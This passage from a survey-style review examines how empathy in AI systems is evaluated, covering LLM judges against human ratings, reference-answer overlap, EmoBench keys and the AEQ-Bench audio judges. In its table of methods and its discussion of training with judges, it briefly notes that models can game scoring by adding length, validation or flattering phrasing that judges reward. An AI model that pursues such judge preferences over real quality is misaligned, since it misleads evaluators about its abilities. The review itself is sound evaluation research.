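She and colleagues compared people's scores with an LLM judge's on conversations that models had written. The two correlated moderately or strongly for most of the models tested, but not for OpenAI's model, to which the judge had given nearly perfect scores. If a judge gives almost every conversation a 5, its scores vary too little to follow people's ratings. She and colleagues advise against using an LLM judge as the only form of evaluation.

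### EmpathyAgent's check

Chen and colleagues checked GPT-4-turbo's ratings in EmpathyAgent on a much smaller scale. People rated 50 samples on every dimension except legality, following the same instructions as GPT-4-turbo. The average intraclass correlation between the human ratings and GPT-4-turbo's was 0.75, which Chen and colleagues call high reliability.

An intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the responses, rather than from differences between raters or random noise. A value of 0.75 means about three quarters of the variation comes from differences between the responses.

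This statistic has several versions, which can give quite different results. Suppose a person rates three responses 4, 6 and 8, while the judge rates them 6, 8 and 10. One version measures only whether the ratings rise and fall together, and gives a perfect 1. Another counts the judge's higher ratings as disagreement and gives 0.67. Other versions describe the average of several raters, which is more reliable than a single rating, so 0.75 for an average of two raters corresponds to only about 0.60 for one. Chen and colleagues do not say which version they used, and they mention a 95% confidence interval without giving its limits.

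An average over all the dimensions can also hide a low score on one of them, just as Gemini's median of .60 in Kumar and colleagues' study hides the .17 for dismissing emotions. A separate figure would be most useful for individual understanding, on which both models in EmpathyAgent scored low. The check also compares people with GPT-4-turbo but not with each other, so the 0.75 can't be compared with how well people agree.

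People and GPT-4-turbo followed the same instructions, so some of their agreement may come from the instructions. For example, a person and a model that followed the warning about water and radios would both give a low mark, even if the tired man in the scene wanted those things.

### Why agreement is not enough

Even a judge that agrees perfectly with experts will not necessarily predict how the recipient of a reply feels. For six of the Perceived Empathy questions, Kumar and colleagues also had ratings from the people who had received the replies. The experts' agreement with these recipients was only .11, while the crowd's was .33. The crowd may have a better sense of what comforts people. Kumar and colleagues suggest instead that recipients and crowd workers both tend to give high marks out of politeness.

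A more direct test is to change the quality in question and see whether the judge notices. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, propose two measures for this:

- **Invariance:** how often the judge keeps its verdict after an edit that should not affect it, such as a change of format.
- **Sensitivity:** how often the judge changes its verdict after an edit that should affect it.

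Neither invariance nor sensitivity alone shows that a model judges well. A judge that gave every reply 7 out of 10 would be perfectly invariant, and one that changed its score after every edit would be perfectly sensitive. Chen, Chen and colleagues also prove that neither measure limits the other, so years of research on judges' stability cannot show that they detect the differences that matter.

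The researchers asked seven judges whether a scientific claim went beyond its evidence. They did not study empathy. A meaningful edit changed how much a sentence claimed, and might replace "this basin" with "all basins" or remove the word "may". A harmless edit might reorder the clauses. Three people independently decided which edits were meaningful, so that no model set the standard for other models. The researchers kept 246 meaningful edits and 96 harmless ones.

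On average, the judges' verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed after only 31.9% of the meaningful ones. The judges detected 44.5% of the edits that extended a claim to a new domain and 21.0% of those that removed a hedge. The 31.9% depends partly on the cut-offs that the researchers applied to the judges' graded scores, which were strict enough to keep verdicts unchanged after at least 90% of the harmless edits. Looser cut-offs would have caught more meaningful edits but produced more false alarms. Even so, an ordinary reliability test would greatly overstate the quality of a judge that is this steady but misses about two thirds of the meaningful edits.

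The same researchers show that a judge can match human labels for the wrong reason. A program that used only surface features, such as length, reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a set of comparisons between chatbots' replies.

The equivalent test for empathy would compare replies that are equally warm but differ in how much understanding of the person they show. Jisun (2026), in *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, wrote 16 pairs of replies that were about equally warm, with one reply in each pair showing a more specific understanding of the person's situation. Jisun scored them with a retrained version of the model that Sharma and colleagues built to apply EPITOME. The retrained model did not reliably give a higher score to the reply that showed more specific understanding, but with only 16 pairs, the test could easily have missed a moderate ability to tell the two replies apart.

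Besides that program, which is not an LLM judge, Jisun had two LLMs, GPT-4o and a model from Moonshot AI, rate replies from three small models. The two judges agreed well on affective empathy (.70 to .84 on a measure similar to kappa) but much less on cognitive empathy (−.02 to .44). Kumar and colleagues' experts also had trouble agreeing on EPITOME's interpretations. Raters can see warmth in the words of a reply, but to judge understanding they have to compare the reply with what the person said and decide what that person probably meant.

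People may not do better on pairs this similar. Jisun recruited six volunteers and first checked whether they could recognise differences in warmth. They made the intended choice only 23 times out of 42, so Jisun drew no conclusions from their ratings.

### When judges agree with the models they judge

Contreras compared 25 models' self-descriptions with human ratings and found almost no relationship. Contreras also had three LLM judges, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rate the same models. No judge rated models from its own developer.

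On responsiveness, which covers adapting to users and engaging with them, the models' self-descriptions correlated at .53 with LLM judges' ratings but only .18 with people's ratings. Checking the self-descriptions only against LLM judges would therefore suggest that models describe themselves fairly accurately, but the human ratings give little support for this. The length and formatting of the replies do not explain the difference. One possible explanation is that developers train most models towards a similar picture of a good assistant, which affects both how a model describes itself and how it rates other models.

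The evidence is suggestive at best. The difference between .53 and .18 is barely statistically significant (p = .04), without any correction for the number of traits. The other four traits showed no clear pattern of this kind.

Contreras also found that the judges' ratings of verbosity correlated at .87 with the number of words in the replies, compared with .44 for people's ratings. Verbosity here means unrequested preambles, disclaimers and offers of further help, so a long answer to a hard question need not be verbose. The human ratings were noisy, with a reliability of only .31, which lowers their correlation with length and may explain much of the gap. The standard correction for noise would raise .44 to about .79, so people may rely on length nearly as much as the judges do. The same correction raises the .18 for responsiveness only to .26, so most of the gap for responsiveness remains.

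Either way, the dependence on length is a problem for scoring empathy. A listener's best response may be very short, and a judge that treats length as a sign of effort or care could give it a lower score.

### Agreement among models

If human ratings are this noisy, perhaps judges should be checked against each other. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, arguing that people agree too little about emotional support, with a correlation of around .45, for their ratings to serve as a standard. They try to show that their scores are trustworthy without using any human ratings.

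One study covers 49 models that talk to a simulated user about troubles such as grief and loneliness. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores the conversations from 1 to 10 on nine dimensions. Leading models scored lowest on advice restraint, which means knowing when not to give advice. Between OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, this score fell by 2.44 points while the average over all nine dimensions fell by only 0.32, so the change barely showed in the average. Telling GPT-5 to listen rather than solve problems raised its score by 3.46 points.

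Other judges also scored GPT-5 as improved, but by less. The improvement was 1.67 points with GPT-5.4 as the judge and 1.50 with the Chinese model GLM-5, less than half of Claude's figure. The conclusion that GPT-5 could hold back when told to looks sound, but the size of the improvement depends on the judge.

Huang, Liu and colleagues then applied their rubric to 74 real conversations between people in distress and human supporters. Claude's scores correlated with those of Qwen3.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-5 at .749 to .850, and those three models' scores correlated with each other at .618 to .786. But the models' combined scores correlated with the participants' own ratings at only about .40. Many participants gave top marks, so there were many ties, and Kendall's tau, which handles ties better, was .15. Kendall's tau is usually lower than the first measure, so the true relationship may not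 be that weak, but both figures are far below the models' agreement with each other.

Huang, Liu and colleagues point out that .40 is close to the .45 that people reach with each other, and they are right that a better judge might not score much higher. The models' agreement probably does show, as they conclude, that their rubric measures a real property of supportive conversation, but that property may not be empathy. Four judges would also agree if they all preferred fluent, fairly long replies full of validation.

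Adding more models cannot rule this out. Language models learn from much of the same text, and developers train them towards similar preferences, so their errors are not independent. In *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) study how to combine several LLM judges and concede the same point about their own method. Without an outside standard, nobody can distinguish a consistent but biased majority from a correct minority.

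A different check by Huang, Liu and colleagues is better evidence of validity. They created artificial models with known behaviour and predicted how the rubric should rank them, and 13 of 16 predictions held. Like the edits by Chen, Chen and colleagues, this tests whether scores change with quality.

### Remedies and what they repair

When a judge compares two replies, it may favour whichever comes first. This bias is easy to reduce, usually by asking twice with the order swapped and averaging the answers. Suppose a judge gives reply A a 70% chance of being better when A comes first, but only 40% when A comes second. The average is 55%, so most of the apparent preference for A in the first comparison came from its position. Swapping the order doesn't correct a preference for long or flattering replies, because moving a reply doesn't change its length or wording.

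Using several judges reduces the effect of one model's quirks. In Huang, Liu and colleagues' study, scores differed about 15 times more between judges than between repeated runs of the same judge, so rerunning the same judge adds little. Qian, Sun and colleagues give less weight to judges with inconsistent preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. They combined eight small models' judgments of news summaries. Simple averaging gave a correlation of .45 with people's rankings, fitting a single ranking to all the judgments raised it to .49, and weighting the judges raised it to .51. Most of the gain therefore came from fitting a single ranking rather than from weighting the judges. They did not test empathy, and checking for consistency would not expose a bias that all the judges share.

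A judge may also favour models from its own developer, and re-scoring with a judge from another company can detect this. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) examines whether models endorse premature decisions more readily when the user is distressed. The main judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was also one of the models tested, so the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 re-score all 324 cases. The two judges' rankings correlated at .89. Claude's scores showed a smaller effect of distress on Gemini Flash than the Gemini judge's did (13.2 points instead of 19.8) but a slightly larger effect on Gemini Pro, so the Gemini judge did not consistently favour its developer's models.

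A judge may also interpret the criteria differently from experts, which calibration against expert ratings addresses. Researchers can put expert-scored examples in the prompt, as Kumar and colleagues did, or try several prompts and keep the one that agrees best with human ratings. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) chose its empathy prompt from five candidates in this second way. A prompt chosen like this will look slightly better than it is unless the final check uses ratings that were not used to choose it. Calibration also passes the human raters' errors on to the judge, so it matters who the raters are. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) uses clinically trained annotators to check its judge. It also records whether a behaviour is present separately from how severe it is, which shows whether raters missed the behaviour or only disagreed about its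 severity.

Evidence-based rubrics make it harder for a judge to score on a vague impression. Huang, Liu and colleagues require the judge to support each score with a quotation from the conversation, so a person can check the reason. *CompanionBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI companions, lists observable signals for each of its ten capabilities and specifies when to score each one. A judge that follows such a rule need not mark a companion down for not asking a question when none was called for.

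Judges can agree much more closely when the criteria are countable. When Huang, Liu and colleagues rewrote a rubric around things that a judge could count, the spread between strong judges' scores fell by 85%. The change barely affected the scores of a weak judge, Qwen2.5-7B, which apparently could not apply even the clearer criteria. Better agreement is less useful if the easily counted behaviours replace the important ones. For example, counting questions is easier than deciding whether they show understanding, but a supporter can ask five questions without understanding the person.

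None of these remedies tests whether the judge responds to empathy itself. To test that, researchers can check whether people prefer the higher-scoring conversations, as in a follow-up experiment in *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026), or they can deliberately alter replies. *EMPA* (2026), for instance, tests whether flattering, templated replies receive lower scores. A similar test for EmpathyAgent would take a response that suits the coin-collecting lawyer and give it, unchanged, to the tired nurse. The response would be just as warm and coherent, so a judge that gave it the same marks for individual understanding would not be measuring that quality.

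## Where the two kinds of score disagree, and ways to combine them

A reference answer sets the same standard for every model, but a good response that doesn't match it scores badly. A judge can accept such a response, but the standard then depends on the judge, so replacing GPT-4-turbo with another model or a person may change which responses score highest. Human judges have the same weakness. Zhou, Cai and Zhang (2025), in *Empathy in large language models*, credit human ratings with capturing people's subjective impressions but also list subjectivity among the method's limits.

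### Water and the radio

Chen and colleagues use both kinds of score in EmpathyAgent, and the two conflict. Under adaptability, the judge marks down habitually fetching water or turning on the radio, but the example answers often include these actions. Both "correct" answers in the test prompt include water. Four of the five preferred answers that guided the choice of all 10,000 reference answers include water, the radio or both. A model that follows the examples closely is therefore likely to lose marks for adaptability.

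The two kinds of score can differ widely, as the example of the coin-collecting lawyer shows. His stored answer is a mug of water, a folder and the radio. Suppose a robot instead fetches a box and some paper, which are both on the permitted list, and asks him about the new coin. None of these actions are in the stored answer, so the robot's Overlap is 0. But they might still help him, since the box could hold his coins, the paper could hold his notes, and he lives alone and might like being asked about the coin.

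| Response to the lawyer | Overlap | Adaptability out of 10 (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Box, paper, a question about the coin | 0 | 9 |
| Mug of water, folder, radio (the stored answer) | 1.00 | 4 |

The adaptability ratings are guesses at how a judge might apply the instructions, not scores from GPT-4-turbo. A lenient judge could give the stored answer an 8, because the instructions criticize a robot that "frequently" does these things, and the mug of water is a single instance.

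The published results do not show how often the two kinds of score conflict. Chen and colleagues scored only GPT-4o and LLaVA both ways, and GPT-4o did better on both. The Llama 3 model they trained on 9,000 reference answers would be the most informative, because it could have learned from those answers to bring water. They report its Overlap but no rubric scores.

Measuring adaptability doesn't really require a judge or a reference answer. A program could count how often a robot responds by fetching water. *ER-EDF*, the 2026 paper on spoken replies, includes a check of this kind. In its system, one model identifies the speaker's emotion, a fixed rule picks a strategy such as calming the person down, and another model replies. A program then tries to identify the speaker's emotion from the reply alone. On one collection of conversations, the program was right 40.6% of the time for Google's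 Gemma 4 with an ordinary prompt and 44.9% for the new system, compared with 25% for guessing. The new system's replies therefore varied more with the speaker's emotion. This doesn't mean they were kinder, since a model that gave angry people one insult and sad people another would also score well.

### What each method costs

| | Matching a reference answer | Judging against criteria |
|---|---|---|
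| Cost | High if people write the answers, then almost nothing per response | Low to set up, but each response takes a model call or a person's time |
| Repeatability | The same response always gets the same score | The score can change with the judge, the prompt or the run |
| Several good answers | Credit only for those that somebody stored | Credit for any that the judge recognises |
| Ease of gaming | A model can copy the usual actions or wording | A model can add length, validation or whatever else the judge likes |
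| Cultural assumptions | Fixed, and open to inspection in the stored answer | Hidden in the judge's preferences |
| Training signal | A clear target, but it teaches imitation | Rewards new good answers, along with the judge's mistakes |

In *CAREBench*, Sun, Gross and colleagues (2026) give a rare breakdown of what human reference answers cost. They paid 1,000 people to describe an emotional event from their own lives and explain what they had thought and felt, at £4.20 per account. Five observers then read each of 500 of these accounts and tried to infer the writer's thoughts and feelings, at £1.68 per reading. With pilot studies and software, the total came to about £9,000. At £4.20 each, accounts for a benchmark the size of EmpathyAgent would cost £42,000.

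Competitions still use reference matching, which suits them because its scores are easy to compute and repeat. *Emotional Support with LLM-based Empathetic Dialogue Generation* (2025) reports BLEU-4, ROUGE-L and METEOR (which also accepts synonyms) for its entry in a 2025 contest on emotional support conversations. However, Chacón Sartori (2026) argues in *EMPATH* that safety benchmarks with a fixed prompt, language and order of turns are easy to scale but miss the failures of emotional-support chatbots, which emerge in multilingual conversations of several turns.

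Training with judges risks circularity. In *Distilling Empathy from Large Language Models* (2025), small models learn empathy from a large model, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash are then used to judge whether their replies are better than those of the untrained versions. If large models share a bias toward validating phrases, the small models learn to use those phrases and the judges then give them higher scores for doing so.

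### Storing more than one answer

The simplest compromise is to keep reference answers but store several for each case. *ER-EDF* has two per turn, both written by a language model. The "natural" one continues the conversation with proportionate empathy, while the "empathy-focused" one explicitly validates the speaker's feelings. Nine people listened to 77 dialogues and ranked the two replies together with the line from the original recording.

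| Source of the dialogues | Natural reply ranked best | Empathy-focused reply ranked best | Original line ranked best |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEMOCAP, acted conversations between two people | 50.9% | 41.6% | 7.5% |
| MELD, scenes from the sitcom *Friends* | 37.7% | 51.3% | 11.0% |

Neither style was more popular in every collection, so a benchmark that stored only one style of reference would have scored replies against the less popular style in one of them. *ER-EDF* compares each reply with both references and averages the results, so a reply that matches one reference perfectly still loses marks for differing from the other. Taking the better of the two scores would avoid that.

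Extra references may not help much. In Chang and colleagues' study of general requests to chatbots, using five good references instead of one raised BLEU's agreement with people by only about two percentage points. The gain could be larger for emotional support, where good replies differ more from one another.

### Multiple-choice keys

A multiple-choice test avoids comparing wordings. The model picks from a few options, and a program checks its choice against a key. *EmoBench* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2024) has 400 such questions in English and Chinese. Half test understanding, and the model has to pick both what a person feels and why. The other half test application, and the model has to pick the most effective thing to do or say.

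In one question that tests emotional understanding, Susan gets a job offer after countless rejections and starts crying. Her mother walks in, sees the tears and runs to hug her. Models tended to answer that the mother feels delight, but nervousness is the better answer because she does not know about the offer. This reference answer is defensible because it follows from what the mother can know.

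The correct answers to application questions are harder to determine. Four team members each divided one point among the options in quarter-point steps, and the option with the highest average became the answer. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.852, which Sabour and colleagues take as a sign that most questions have an objectively correct answer.

They also designed the questions to produce that agreement. When two options seemed equally good, they rewrote one to make it impractical, and they used only situations that all the annotators had experienced. The questions are therefore a sound test of whether a model avoids clearly worse choices, but they provide little evidence of how well it chooses between two good ones, which is most of what fitting a response to a person involves.

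The answer key can also contain a cultural assumption. In one example, Peter's best friend jokes that Peter is the reason their group keeps losing at video games. Models tended to apologise and promise to improve, while Sabour and colleagues favour gentle humour because it suits a friend's teasing. That is right among many friends, but in some families or cultures an apology would be the gracious reply. Because the key states its preferred answer, readers who disagree can at least see exactly what to object to.

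EmoBench also has the baselines that EmpathyAgent lacks. Random choices would get 24.1% of the application questions right but only 2.6% of the understanding questions, because each understanding question needs two correct picks. GPT-4's English scores of 75.5% on application and 59.8% on understanding therefore don't show that it applied emotional knowledge better than it understood emotions. Those scores are from 2024 and are now out of date.

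When a benchmark's format is public, developers can also train models on similar questions. *From Emotion Classification to Emotional Reasoning* (2026) describes training models on synthetic questions that mirror EmoBench's structure, then testing them on EmoBench. The training data excludes the test questions, but part of any gain could still come from familiarity with the format.

### Judges who see a reference

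Another compromise is to show the judge a reference answer and let it decide whether a differently worded response is just as good. This works only if the judge uses the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, January 2026) tested this with factual questions. Thirteen language models judged whether an answer agreed with the reference they were given, which the researchers sometimes replaced with a wrong one. For a question about the best goalkeeper, they might replace Gianluigi Buffon with Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper, or with Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer. A judge following its instructions should then accept an answer that names the replacement.

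Many judges did not follow the reference when it was replaced. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% with unrelated replacements. Half of the answers matched the reference, so a judge that rejected every answer would have scored about the same. With plausible replacements, its accuracy fell from 99.1% to 77.1%. The problem nearly disappeared when the replacement matched the judge's own answer, so the judges could follow the procedure but relied on their own knowledge over the reference.

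Instructions helped only partly. On the science questions with unrelated replacements, a firmer prompt cut GPT-4o's loss from 48.7 points to 34.1, but asking the model to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2. GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points, which suggests that newer models are safer, although Lee and colleagues conclude that larger models are not.

The study did not cover empathy, where a judge's assumptions are harder to identify. Suppose a benchmark's makers know that a grieving man wants to be alone, so their reference response is for the robot to leave the room. A judge that assumes grieving people need company might mark the robot down for leaving. Sometimes, though, the judge is there to overrule the reference, as with the lawyer's box and paper. Researchers therefore have to tell the judge whether the reference is a fact to accept or one example of a good response.

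A reference can also set the scoring scale instead of supplying a correct answer. *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (2026) gives the judge three examples for each criterion, which experts had scored 1, 3 and 5. The examples come from other conversations, so they show what each score means without giving the judge a particular reply to look for. The prompt also describes seven common mistakes in supporting people and gives better alternatives. The examples and descriptions limit how far the judge's standard can drift, while still letting it credit replies that no one anticipated.

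The reference can be a single fact, such as the speaker's emotion. *Reflecting Twice before Speaking with Empathy* (2026), a paper on spoken dialogue, uses GPT-4 to rate transcripts, which leave out the speaker's tone. It also gives GPT-4 emotion labels that another program predicted from the audio. These labels supply some of the missing information, but if the program labels sarcasm as joy, GPT-4 starts with the wrong label.

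### Matching only the emotional words

*ER-EDF* introduces two versions of BERTScore that focus on emotion. EmoBERT compares only words that appear in a dictionary of empathy and distress. EmpBERT compares all the words but replaces the underlying language model with one trained to recognise emotions in conversation.

The earlier example of the vacuuming robot shows a likely weakness of EmoBERT. "Turn on the television" and "turn on the vacuum" differ only in an unemotional word, so a metric that filters out such words would probably miss the difference. EmoBERT measures how closely a reply's emotional wording matches the reference, so a reply that proposes an unsuitable action could still score well.

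EmoBERT and EmpBERT each agreed with people on about 75% of pairs, no more often than a rule that always chose the new system's reply would have. In each pair, one reply came from a model using the new system and the other from the same model with an ordinary prompt. People preferred the new system's reply about 80% of the time, averaged over the five models in the study.

The strength of each metric's preference for a reply added a little information, though even less for EmpBERT (a correlation of 0.13 with people's choices) than for EmoBERT. The comparison also omits ordinary BERTScore, so it does not show whether focusing on emotion helped.

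### Combining many scores

If every metric has its own faults, averaging several might cancel some of them out. Rao, Liang and Jiang (2026), in *EMPATH*, an unrelated work with the same name as Chacón Sartori's benchmark, combine four kinds of score for each turn of a conversation:

- models trained to predict empathy ratings
- large language models
- older metrics for dialogue
- a new "emotional distance" metric, which checks whether the tone of a reply suits the context

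If a user expresses joy, for instance, emotional distance gives a better score to a cheerful reply. Matching the user's emotion works less well for anger. A furious person rarely wants a furious reply, which is why *ER-EDF* prescribes calming language.

Rao and colleagues start by combining the scores that correlate least with each other, and do not use human ratings to decide how to combine them. This approach is sound when every score is partly right. Suppose two metrics each correlate at 0.40 with human ratings. If the metrics are uncorrelated with each other, their average correlates with the ratings at 0.57. If they correlate with each other at 0.80, their average correlates with the ratings at only 0.42, because they mostly repeat the same information.

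But a rule based only on low correlations cannot distinguish a metric that adds independent insight from random numbers, which also correlate with nothing. Averaging pure noise into a metric with a correlation of 0.40 lowers that correlation to 0.28. People still have to choose sensible components, and Rao and colleagues checked theirs by removing components and observing how the results changed.

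The ensemble produced the best results on data from a contest to predict empathy, emotion and personality from conversations and reactions to news, described in *Findings of WASSA 2024 Shared Task on Empathy and Personality Detection* (Giorgi, Sedoc and colleagues, 2024). On a second collection, EmpatheticExchanges, the contest winner's correlation was 0.4066 and the ensemble's was 0.4860. This is a rise of 0.08, or about 20% in relative terms, which Rao and colleagues report as an 8% improvement. The share of the variation in ratings that the score accounts for, which is the square of the correlation, rose from 17% to 24%. That is real progress, but about three quarters of the variation is still unexplained, though some of that must be noise in the ratings.

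### Which method suits which stage

A script alone can check whether a plan is legal, meaning that the simulator can run it. An illegal plan helps nobody, however kind it is, so legality works better as a condition that every response must meet than as one of eight averaged scores.

An answer key also suits the factual reading of a scene, as long as it covers only what an observer could work out. The lawyer's key should include "he has a new coin" but not "he spent the day in court". For real events, the best key comes from the person who lived through them. In *CAREBench*, observers tended to overestimate how urgent an event was and reported fewer emotions than the people concerned, so a majority vote among observers would have built those errors into the key.

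The format of the answer key also matters. Sun and colleagues conclude that models still fall short at explaining why someone feels an emotion, even where they predict the emotion as well as human observers do. But they scored the explanations with BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore, which can penalise a correct explanation for being worded differently from the reference. Multiple-choice questions about causes, like those in EmoBench, would avoid this problem.

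For actions, an answer key is more useful for ruling out bad choices than for identifying the best one. Almost everyone would agree that the robot should not vacuum around the exhausted nurse, but whether she would prefer television or silence depends on her, so annotators can't settle it by majority vote.

Comfort and fit to the person mostly cannot be scored against a reference answer, because people want different amounts of empathy for the same problem. In *SENSE-7* (2025), a study of people's conversations with AI, participants who were better at managing their feelings by rethinking a situation wanted less empathy when they discussed personal or work issues. A very warm reference reply would suit some people and irritate others with the same problem. A reference-free judge has the same limitation unless it is given information about the person.

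The methods can therefore be combined. For the nurse, a script would check that the robot's actions are possible, and comparison with an answer key would show whether the robot has recognized that the mess is gone and she is tired. A judge would then rate the comfort the robot offers, given those facts but no stored response. Lee and colleagues' results give some reason to expect this to work, because judges followed the reference more closely on fast-changing facts, where their prior beliefs were probably weaker. A language model has no prior beliefs about whether an invented nurse has cleaned her living room, though it may have strong ones about what tired people like.

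Researchers could still calculate Overlap to choose which responses to read. When a response has a high rating but no overlap with the stored answers, like the lawyer's box and paper, either the stored answers lack something good or the judge overrated kind words. A person reading the response can usually tell which.

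## Empathy in tone of voice

"I'm so sorry to hear that" can comfort someone if the speaker says it slowly and quietly. In a quick, bright voice it sounds scripted, and with a drawn-out "so" it can be mocking. The transcript is the same each time, but the pitch, pace, loudness and pauses differ. Researchers call these paralinguistic cues. The person in trouble uses them too. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "I'm fine", which can express reassurance, irritation, sarcasm or distress.

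A test of spoken empathy has to check whether a reply suits the way the person spoke and whether it sounds caring. Many automatic scores measure neither. The metrics in *ER-EDF*, such as EmoBERT, compare only the wording of replies, even when the replies respond to recorded speech.

In many voice assistants, one program transcribes the user's speech, a language model writes a reply, and another program reads it aloud. If the first program passes on only the words, the user's tone is lost. An omni-modal model is a single model that takes in several kinds of input, such as text, audio and images, so it can in principle respond to tone. Many omni-modal models also produce speech.

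### How AEQ-Bench varies context and tone

*AEQ-Bench*, by Luo and colleagues, tests omni-modal models both as speakers and as judges of other models' speech. Each of its 1,885 items gives the model a recording of a person speaking and a short written context, and the model has to reply to the speaker.

In 1,449 of the items, the recording stays the same and the context changes. The recordings come from the sitcom *Friends*, podcasts and YouTube videos. In one of them, the speaker mentions "people over a certain age" and "more than an acre" of something. The reference reply offers help with accessibility if the context is about visiting a store in person, and suggests similar large properties if it is about investing.

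In the other 436 items, the tone changes while the words and context stay the same. Each of 109 contexts comes with a sentence that a speaker recorded four times, in amused, disgusted, angry and neutral voices. For example, "Sometimes you really need to quarrel to solve problems" suggests frustration and a need for validation when the speaker sounds angry, but it is a practical opinion about conflict when the speaker sounds calm.

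Only this second, smaller part requires a model to detect anything in the speech beyond the words. A model with a perfect transcript could do well on the first part without detecting tone.

Luo and colleagues had GPT write the contexts to fit existing recordings. Human annotators found about 70% of them coherent and revised the rest. The researchers then scored the models' replies on six measures.

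| Measure | What it assesses | Scale | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modality reliance | Whether the reply draws on the written context, the utterance or both | Four categories, including failure | GPT-5, from text |
| Naturalness | Whether the model talks like a person instead of analysing the speaker | 1–4 | GPT-5, from text |
| Discrimination | How much the replies vary when the context or tone changes | 1–6 | GPT-5, from text |
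| Coherence | Whether the reply fits the context and utterance | Good, fair, poor | Omni-modal models, from audio |
| Supportiveness | Whether the words acknowledge feelings and offer help without judging | Good, fair, poor | Omni-modal models, from audio |
| Delivery | Whether the voice sounds supportive, given its tone, pace and pauses | Good, fair, poor | Omni-modal models, from audio |

Delivery is the only measure of how the reply sounds. GPT-5 judges modality reliance from a transcript of the utterance, so a reply can get credit for using the audio when it has used only the words. The discrimination scale also oddly gives a 5 to replies that differ clearly but follow a template, and a 4 to replies that differ significantly and adapt to the context.

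### Replies that barely change with tone

Luo and colleagues tested nine models, most of which are now old. The table shows the discrimination scores for five of them, split by what changed.

| Model | Naturalness (1–4) | Discrimination when context changes, *Friends* lines (1–6) | Discrimination when tone changes (1–6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-audio | 3.95 | 4.85 | 2.17 |
| Baichuan-Omni | 3.88 | 5.15 | 3.08 |
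| Qwen3-Omni | 3.77 | 5.14 | 2.77 |
| Qwen-Audio | 2.37 | 4.78 | 4.63 |
| Flamingo | 2.27 | 4.10 | 2.66 |

Qwen-Audio had the highest discrimination score overall, 4.86, but ranked eighth of nine on naturalness. It was designed partly for analysing audio, and it tended to describe the speaker instead of answering. A model that tells an angry person that the speaker sounds angry, and an amused person that the speaker sounds amused, gives very different replies, but neither offers much comfort. Discrimination should therefore be read together with naturalness.

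GPT-4o-audio's score of 2.17 is more worrying. A 2 on this scale means the same content with small changes of wording, so the most natural speaker of the nine gave nearly the same answer to an angry person as to an amused one, although it adapted well when the written context changed. The other models that produce speech showed the same pattern, scoring between 2.34 and 3.08 when the tone changed. Some of this may be reasonable, since one sensible reply can suit two moods, but replies to four quite different tones should usually differ in more than wording.

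People rated the two Qwen-Omni models highest on delivery. Luo and colleagues found that the models often spoke flatly, even when their words were supportive. They also tried to score the emotion in the models' voices but gave up, partly because the voices were mostly neutral and partly because the GPT and Qwen judges relied mainly on the text.

### Agreement on how a voice sounds

To check the judges, twelve student annotators rated replies from the five models that produce speech, with two annotators rating each reply. Luo and colleagues then compared how the annotators and the judges ranked pairs of replies. On delivery, GPT-4o-audio agreed with the annotators in 88.7% of comparisons, while the annotators agreed with each other in 86.5%.

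Both figures depend on a generous definition of agreement. Two raters count as agreeing if they prefer the same reply or if both rate the replies equal. They also count as agreeing if one rates the replies equal and the other rates them no more than one point apart. On a scale with only three levels, this condition covers many cases.

If two annotators choose their marks at random, each has nine equally likely ways to mark a pair of replies. Three are ties, three favour the first reply and three favour the second. In four of the six that are not ties, the marks differ by one point.

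- Both annotators tie: 1/3 × 1/3 = 3/27
- Both prefer the same reply: 2 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 6/27
- One ties and the other sees a one-point difference: 2 × 1/3 × 4/9 = 8/27

They would agree in 17 of 27 cases, or about 63%, without listening to anything. The 86.5% agreement between people is clearly better, but less impressive than it looks. Luo and colleagues also report an intraclass correlation of 0.86 between people's delivery ratings, which is better evidence that the annotators agreed because it doesn't use the tie rule.

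The 63% applies only to agreement between two people. For the comparison with models, Luo and colleagues average the two annotators' marks, which produces half-points and makes ties rarer. The rule is still lenient, because a judge that gave every reply the same mark would tie on every pair and count as agreeing whenever the two replies' average marks from people were within one point of each other. If the people had marked at random, this would happen in 71 of 81 cases, or 88%, almost exactly GPT-4o-audio's score.

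GPT-4o-audio may have come close to being such a judge. On the podcast and YouTube items, where its agreement with people was 100%, its average marks for the five models ranged only from 1.88 to 1.98 (1 is good, 2 is fair and 3 is poor), so it probably rated nearly everything "fair".

The average marks on the items with varied tone show what the agreement figure hides.

| Model speaking | People's mark | GPT-4o-audio's mark | Qwen3-Omni's mark |
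|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | 1.28 | 1.88 | 1.07 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 1.41 | 1.86 | 1.07 |
| GPT-4o-audio | 1.90 | 1.83 | 1.00 |
| Baichuan-Omni | 1.95 | 1.99 | 1.48 |
| LLaMA-Omni2 | 2.32 | 1.95 | 1.28 |

People heard a large difference between the Qwen models and GPT-4o-audio, but both AI judges ranked GPT-4o-audio first. A bias towards their own voices can't fully explain this, because Qwen3-Omni also ranked GPT-4o-audio above itself. The judges' scores may reflect what GPT-4o-audio said rather than how it sounded.

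When Luo and colleagues changed the scale to five points, judgments made directly from audio agreed with people's only 43% of the time, down from 88.7%. Part of the fall is due to the finer scale, which makes agreement harder. But if the same tie rule applies, random ratings on five levels would agree with people's about half the time, so 43% is no better than guessing.

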